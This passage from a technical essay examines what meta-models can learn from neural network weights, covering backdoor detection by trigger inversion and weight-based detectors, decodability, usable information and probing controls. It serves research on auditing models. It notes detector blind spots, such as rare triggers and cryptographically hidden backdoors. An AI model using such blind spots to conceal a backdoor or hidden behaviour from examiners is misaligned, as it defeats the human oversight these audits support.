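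| Test on labelled data | labelled examples | collecting the examples | accuracy with a known margin of error | rare triggers; training history |
| Learned queries | a zoo with matching inputs and outputs | training the zoo and queries | a prediction or probability | behaviour that no query affects; differences between networks with the same function |
| Trigger inversion | clean examples and usually the weights | a separate search for each class | a candidate trigger to test | triggers that break the search's assumptions |
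| Activation reading | internal access and relevant inputs | running the network and training a reader | information about the network's state on those inputs | behaviour that the inputs don't activate |

Reading the weights has its clearest advantage on questions about training history, because weights can hold traces of training that don't affect the outputs. But training choices usually do affect the outputs a little, so queries may still provide indirect evidence.

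Weights are also useful when an examiner has no suitable data or doesn't know the trigger. The interpreter adapters of Goel and colleagues worked without the trigger too, but the method involved running the model, so the result isn't evidence that reading weights alone works.

Testing is the better way to measure performance if representative data is available, because it observes the network directly, while a meta-model's prediction depends on the network resembling those in the zoo. If a model is available only through an online service that shows nothing but its outputs, the only usable methods in the table are testing, learned queries and a few versions of trigger inversion.

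The methods can also work in sequence, with a fast weight-based detector selecting networks for a slower search. If each of the 100,000 networks in the earlier example had ten classes, trigger inversion at 14.6 seconds per class would take one machine 169 days to check them all. Searching only the 5,090 networks that the detector flagged would take less than nine days, but would leave out about five of the 100 networks with backdoors.

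## What decodability shows about information in weights

Even when a meta-model correctly predicts a network's optimiser or training dataset from its weights, whether the network contains this information depends on the definition of information. The same weights can contain it under one sensible definition but not under another.

### An operational definition

The definition of "encoded" that fits meta-model experiments is decodability. A fact about training is decodable from the weights if a meta-model can predict it for unseen networks better than a baseline can. Decodability depends on both the class of meta-models and the population of networks, such as those produced by a model zoo's training recipe.

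Decodability depends on the population of networks, because weights can only provide information about a property that varies across it. If a zoo contains some networks trained on digits and others trained on photographs, a network's first-layer filters may show which dataset it was trained on. The same filters add no information about the dataset when every network in the zoo was trained on digits, because the dataset is already known. Decodability also depends on the class of decoders. For example, a graph network can distinguish some networks that have identical layer-wise statistics, which a decoder given only those statistics cannot do.

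Whether two networks compute the same function, by contrast, doesn't depend on a population or a meta-model. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) separates properties of the function, such as accuracy, from properties of the weights, such as their size or the curvature of the loss around them. The network (2, −1, 3, 4) and its rescaled copy (6, −1, 1, 4) compute the same function, but their squared weights add up to 30 and 54. Their accuracy is therefore the same, so a perfect predictor of accuracy must give both networks the same value, while a perfect predictor of weight size must give them different values.

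### Why weights can reveal more than the function

Mutual information, written $I(P;W)$, is the average amount by which learning the weights $W$ reduces uncertainty about a property $P$. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If the architecture is known, the weights determine the function $f$, which gives

$$I(P;W) = I(P;f) + I(P;W \mid f) \;\ge\; I(P;f).$$

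This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that computing something from data cannot add information about anything else. The term $I(P;W \mid f)$ measures how much more the weights reveal about $P$ to someone who already knows the whole function. It is zero when $P$ is accuracy on a fixed distribution of examples, because the function determines that accuracy, but it can be large when $P$ is a fact about training. Han and colleagues note that weights reflect the dynamics of optimisation as well as knowledge of the task.

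An extreme case shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose half the networks in a population were trained with Adam and half with SGD. Every Adam run ends at (2, −1, 3, 4), and every SGD run ends at (6, −1, 1, 4). Before anyone looks at a network, its optimiser is uncertain by exactly one bit. Checking whether the first weight is greater than 4 removes all the uncertainty, so

$$I(P;W) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

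But every network in the population computes $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The function is the same whichever optimiser produced it, so

$$I(P;f) = 0 \text{ bits}.$$

An examiner with access to the weights can identify the optimiser every time by applying a one-line rule. An examiner who can only run the networks does no better than chance, however many inputs they try.

Real training never produces such a tidy population, but there is a reason to expect traces of this kind. For a neuron $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, the gradients of the loss $L$ satisfy

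$$a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Plain gradient descent with very small steps and no weight decay therefore keeps $a^2 - w^2$ at its starting value. A neuron that starts with a difference of 5 can end at $w = 2$, $a = 3$, where the difference is $9 - 4 = 5$, but not at $w = 6$, $a = 1$, where it is −35. Adam rescales each gradient separately, so it doesn't keep the difference constant. The relative size of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights could then indicate which optimiser was used. Rescaling those weights can change their relative size without changing the network's function.

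Networks trained with different optimisers usually compute different functions too. In practice, both terms on the right of the equation are probably above zero, and a meta-classifier's accuracy doesn't show how much each contributes.

Running a network can reveal everything in its weights, including information missing from its outputs, if the examiner also records the values of its hidden neurons. Sarangi and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks with a smooth activation function, such as tanh, that never gives the same output for two different inputs. The recorded values give a set of linear equations for each layer's weights. If the widest layer, counting the input, has 784 values, almost any 785 inputs are enough to recover the weights of almost any such network.

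### Information that someone can use

Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, so they have as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. But they are useless to a reader without the key or the computing power. Similarly, if a network's owner encrypts the weights file, the file's mutual information with the optimiser stays the same, but no practical meta-model could predict the optimiser from it.

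Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class $\mathcal V$ of predictors. For a meta-model $g$ that assigns a probability to each possible value of $P$, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the class can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(P \mid W) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g[W](P)\big].$$

Let $H_{\mathcal V}(P)$ be the same quantity for predictors that receive no weights. The usable information is the difference,

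$$I_{\mathcal V}(W \to P) = H_{\mathcal V}(P) - H_{\mathcal V}(P \mid W).$$

This formalizes the operational definition and makes the predictor class $\mathcal V$ and the baseline explicit. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with errors of a fixed spread, the result is $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the target.

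Take a yes-or-no property with equally common answers, and a meta-model that always gives 90% to one answer and is right 90% of the time. Its average loss is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the class offers at least 0.53 bits of usable information. It may offer more, because a better member of the class could exist. Scores on unseen networks are estimates of a lower bound, and a bad score may say little. In round 13 of the TrojAI competitions, for example, the linear backdoor detector had a higher loss than answering 50% every time. Usable information can't be negative, because the definition requires the class to include predictors that ignore the weights. The detector had simply failed to find even those.

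Processing can increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. Decryption makes the content of a coded message usable, and layer-wise statistics predicted the accuracy of small CNNs better than the raw weights did. Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, its input gives far more usable information about its output than the output gives about the input. Goel and colleagues compared their results to such a function, because their interpreters could name a model's hidden topic but never its trigger.

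Xu and colleagues also derive a guarantee on how closely a sample can estimate usable information. For collections the size of most model zoos, the guarantee is weak. With 1,758 networks, as in the training set of Eilertsen and colleagues, and log-probabilities limited to between −5 and 5, one term of the possible error is already

$$2 \times 5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 20}{1{,}758}} \approx 0.58,$$

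for a guarantee that holds at least 90% of the time. A yes-or-no property has at most 0.69 on the same scale, and the guarantee adds another term for the complexity of the class. Testing the finished meta-model on separate networks gives a more useful answer.

Researchers disagree about whether to restrict the predictor. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that probing, which trains a small classifier to predict a property from a network's internal activity, estimates mutual information, and that researchers should therefore always use the best probe available. The paper accepts that, on this view, a language model's internal representation of a sentence contains as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. By the same standard, an encrypted weight file is as informative as an unencrypted one. The standard is right for deciding whether any examiner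 could ever recover a fact, but it is a poor guide to what an actual examiner can find.

A short seed determines all of a network's initial weights, but the weights look like thousands of unrelated values to an observer with limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of the structure such an observer can learn from data, which excludes unpredictable content such as the output of pseudorandom generators.

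### Control tasks

A powerful predictor can score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with probes that label each word's part of speech from the internal activity of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, so every occurrence of "dog" might get label 17. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

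| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes label parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons learns random labels almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's activity is organised by part of speech. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0).

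Control tasks have to be changed before they can be used with meta-models. The test for words works because "dog" appears in both the training and the test text, so a probe can memorise its label. If a researcher gives every network in a zoo its own random label, a meta-model can't predict the labels of unseen networks however much it memorises, so the control score will always be close to guessing. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles labels in this way ten times and measures how much lower a probe's error is with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. When the probe trained on shuffled labels can do no better than a constant guess, that reduction in squared error is $R^2$.

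A researcher can run a more revealing control by giving one random label to each group of related networks. In Schürholt and colleagues' zoos with fixed seeds, each group would be the networks that share one of the 40 starting points. A meta-model that predicts these random labels is recognising the starting points, and its control score shows how much of its score on the real labels this could explain.

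Shuffling labels within groups tests whether a zoo is confounded. In the earlier example of 400 networks, a meta-classifier that detects only the optimiser names the dataset correctly 90% of the time. If we shuffle the dataset labels among the Adam networks, and separately among the SGD networks, each group keeps its 90–10 split between the datasets, so a meta-classifier trained on the shuffled labels can still score 90%. The selectivity is therefore zero, which reveals the confound. A meta-classifier that detected real traces of the images could reach 100% on the true labels but only about 90% on the shuffled ones.

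*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies both group controls to probes of language models, where the likely confound is a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes outperform the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.28 AUC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

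A high score on a control task also needs interpretation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a method that had looked highly selective by other tests reached 74.5% on random word labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real labels. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't encode a random task. ELMo's activity does contain the identity of each word, just as a network's weights contain traces of its starting point.

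### A rival definition based on damage

In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017), Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto define the information in weights as $I(w;\mathcal D)$, the mutual information between the weights and the training dataset. This definition needs no meta-model. The mutual information is zero if the weights are constant or pure noise, and very large if they memorise the data. Adding noise to the weights limits it.

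Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, develop a version for a single trained network. They ask how precisely someone would have to store each weight for the network to keep doing its task. If a weight can change at random without affecting the loss, it contains no information about the task. Formally, they choose a distribution $Q$ of perturbed weights that minimises

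$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[L_{\mathcal D}(w)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P_0).$$

The first term is the training loss under the perturbations. $P_0$ is a reference distribution chosen before seeing the data, and KL is the extra description length needed to encode weights drawn from $Q$ with a code designed for $P_0$. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises precision. The information in the weights is the KL term at the minimum.

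Suppose $P_0$ gives each weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight that doesn't affect the loss can keep that distribution, at a cost of zero. A weight of 0.5 that must be accurate to within a standard deviation of 0.01 costs

$$\tfrac12\big(0.01^2 + 0.5^2 - 1 - \ln 0.01^2\big) \approx 4.2 \text{ nats},$$

or about 6.1 bits.

This damage measure and decodability can give opposite results. A bias just before batch normalisation has no effect on the output, so it contains no information by the damage measure, yet it may identify the optimiser perfectly. Conversely, suppose every network in a zoo shares the same frozen early layers. Damaging those layers would ruin any of the networks, so they contain a lot of information by that measure. But they are identical throughout the zoo, so no meta-model can predict anything from them.

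The two definitions serve different purposes. Achille and colleagues want to bound a network's loss on new data, and weights that need less precision give a better bound. Their measure quantifies how much the task depends on the weights but doesn't identify what the information is about. An examiner who wants to know how a network was trained needs the decodability definition.

### From decodable to present and used

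If a meta-model beats the baseline on networks that are truly new to it, by more than chance would explain, then the property and the weights are related in that population, because no predictor could do this if the two were independent. Decodability therefore shows that information about the property is present in the weights. The meta-model may still be detecting something that is only correlated with the property. For example, a meta-classifier can identify a network's training dataset by detecting an optimiser that was used more often with that dataset.

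When a general-purpose language model is used to decode weights, a correct answer may come from the model's prior expectations rather than from the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 received every weight of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools for running them, and was asked to name the training dataset. It correctly named CIFAR-10 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 90% confidence in one case, but it also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. When the weights of a CIFAR-10 network were scrambled, it still answered CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell to 45%.

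A model that always answered "CIFAR-10" would be right about every CIFAR-10 network without using any information from the weights. Claude did use some information from the weights, because it described a network trained on Japanese characters as processing greyscale strokes even though the prompt called the input a colour image. The study consists mostly of single runs on one model, which are too few to estimate how much information Claude used.

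It is much less safe to conclude that a network uses decodable information than that it contains it. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode what a person is seeing from brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that decodable information reveals what the brain represents, and argue that it is false. For language models, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them.

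Information can be decodable from a network even when the network's output doesn't reflect it. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe of the final layer recovered the correct answer to 74% of the questions the model had got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns against reading too much into such results. A successful probe shows that this classifier can recover the information, but not why the model chose another answer.

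A network may not use information that can be decoded from its weights. In the worked case, the scale of the first neuron completely reveals the optimiser but has no influence on the output. Showing that a network uses decodable information requires evidence that changing the relevant weights changes what the network does.

### From undecodable to absent, and from same function to same information

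Failing to predict a property from a network's weights is only weak evidence that the weights lack that information. The ordinary graph network, for example, did no better than guessing on Blended backdoors, even though layer-wise statistics detected them almost perfectly.

The graph network was capable in principle. Dayan and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, most of the leading encoders that respect neuron order are equally expressive. Within any bounded range of weights, these encoders can approximate every continuous property of the function the network computes as closely as one likes. They can do the same for properties of the weights that don't depend on neuron order, as long as no two neurons in a hidden layer have exactly the same bias, which is almost always the case after training. The theorems show that a suitable meta-model exists, but they don't show that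 a few hundred examples are enough to find it.

Small test sets can also hide a real signal. If a detector's true accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no property is 55%, it would pass a standard significance test on 100 networks only about a quarter of the time.

Cryptographic results show that some backdoors can be made computationally infeasible to find, even with full access to the weights. Failing to decode a property from weights therefore shows only that a particular class of meta-model, trained on a particular number of networks, found no signal above a certain size.

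It is also wrong to assume that two networks with the same function carry the same information. They do for any property that depends only on the function, but the worked case shows that they may not for facts about training. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how wide the freedom is, using networks with two layers of weights and no activation function. Such a network computes $W_2W_1x$, and for any invertible matrix $Q$ the replacement

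$$W_1 \mapsto QW_1, \qquad W_2 \mapsto W_2Q^{-1}$$

leaves the function unchanged while transforming the hidden layer. For one task, the researchers found weights that solved it perfectly and arranged the hidden representations of its items in the shape of an elephant.

Training that favours small weights narrows the range of possible solutions. The training data determine the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, except for a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. If that rotation or reflection comes only from the random initial weights, it carries no information about the data or the optimiser. Braun and colleagues also find that solutions robust to noise in the weights must have task-specific hidden representations, while solutions robust to noise in the inputs need not. Strong weight decay might therefore erase some traces of training, making networks that compute the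 same function more alike in the information they contain.

Whether two representations or sets of weights carry the same information also depends on the observer. For internal activity, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that representations can look different to a restricted predictor and identical to a more flexible one, and that two representations can support the same task equally well while discarding different irrelevant details of the input. For weights, a linear meta-model treats (2, −1, 3, 4) and (6, −1, 1, 4) as different, but an encoder built to ignore rescaling treats them as the same, so it can't recover the optimiser in the worked case.

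### Controls for stronger claims

The simplest control is to alter the test networks without changing their function. If reordering or rescaling a network's neurons changes the prediction, the meta-model can't be measuring the function alone. In the worked example, rescaling (6, −1, 1, 4) to (2, −1, 3, 4) would switch the answer from SGD to Adam, which shows that the prediction depends on the scale of the weights. If reordering doesn't change the prediction, the result is less informative, because layer-wise statistics, like the function, don't depend on the order of the neurons.

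Atkinson shows that a meta-model can perform poorly if it hasn't learned to handle reordering. He took a pretrained image classifier, gave 400,000 of its weights new random values, and retrained it 60,000 times, each time to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object. He then trained a transformer to identify the object from the retrained weights. The right object was among its top ten guesses 47% of the time. Adding up to 400 reordered copies of each network to the transformer's training set raised this to 86%.

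He also ran the opposite test, moving neurons without moving their connections. This should destroy the network's behaviour but leave the distribution of weights in each layer intact. The meta-model's accuracy should then have fallen to the guessing rate if it had captured only behaviour, and stayed the same if it had used only layer-wise statistics. After he scrambled one layer, accuracy fell but remained far above guessing, and it kept falling as he scrambled more. The meta-model apparently relied on both kinds of evidence.

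For classifiers, the order of the output neurons is worth testing separately. In the study of Claude Opus 5.5, the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network were reordered so that the vehicle classes were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group at its new positions but named its members by CIFAR-10's usual order, calling the automobile output "deer". All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. Claude had read the grouping from the weights but evidently supplied the names from memory.

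Pairs of networks with matching behaviour help to separate information about the function from other information in the weights. A researcher could train one network with Adam and then train another with SGD to copy its outputs. If a meta-classifier still identifies the optimiser in such pairs, it is probably using something beyond the behaviour. However, two networks can match on tests and still compute different functions. Sarangi and colleagues prove that if two ReLU networks agree on enough random inputs, their outputs are very likely to be close on average over the distribution those inputs came from, but a backdoor that rarely activates may barely change that average. If a trigger appears in one input in a million and changes the output by 1, the root-mean-square difference between a clean network and a backdoored one is only 0.001.

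A third control holds back an entire dataset, trigger type or pretrained backbone from training, so that the meta-model can't succeed by recognising familiar cases. Atkinson ran a mild version by testing his meta-model on networks trained to recognise two kinds of object instead of one. Its top ten guesses included at least one of the two objects 56% of the time, against 2% for random guessing, but included both only 8% of the time. Some of what the meta-model had learned carried over to these networks, but a complete account of what each network recognised should have ranked both objects near the top.

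Shuffling labels within groups, as described above, tests whether a known confound could explain the score, but it can't rule out a confound that nobody recorded.

The most direct evidence on whether a network uses a trace comes from editing the weights that the meta-model relies on. If setting the biases before batch normalisation to zero stops a meta-classifier from identifying the optimiser but leaves every output of the network unchanged, then the trace was real but the network didn't use it. With a backdoor, researchers hope that reversing the suspicious changes will stop the trigger from working without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

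Edits are imperfect evidence because they create networks unlike any in the zoo, and a prediction may change for that reason alone. Random edits of the same size to other weights in the same layers provide a comparison.

### Whether an unexplained meta-model counts as interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and researchers disagree about whether a meta-model belongs to it. On a strict view, a method counts only if it helps people understand the network's internal computation. A detector that outputs "backdoored, 97%" doesn't do this. It may even leave people with more to understand, since Atkinson's transformer uses 400 million weights of its own to read 400,000.

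On the broader view, a meta-model that reliably reports what a network learned gives its users knowledge about the network, whether or not anyone can follow the meta-model's reasoning. The method can also improve with more training examples, whereas tracing a computation by hand takes skilled work for every network. Atkinson starts from this idea, asking why researchers don't simply learn a function from weights to interpretations. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* finds no evidence that Claude traced the networks' computations, but still counts Claude's recovery of real structure from the weights as a form of interpretation.

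Much of the disagreement is about how well readings work on networks outside the zoo. Someone who understands why a reading works can predict where it will fail. For example, there is a plausible explanation for the rule that failed CIFAR-10 networks have small last-layer biases, and it implies that the rule should break on unbalanced data. A test score alone doesn't show where a reading will fail. There are also the fewest labelled examples to learn from in the cases where examiners most want help, such as a model that behaves perfectly on every available test.

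The strict view seems right about the meta-model by itself, which is a measuring instrument. But researchers can gain understanding from an instrument by investigating what it responds to, as Eilertsen and colleagues did when they linked their dataset classifier's success to edge detectors in the first layer.
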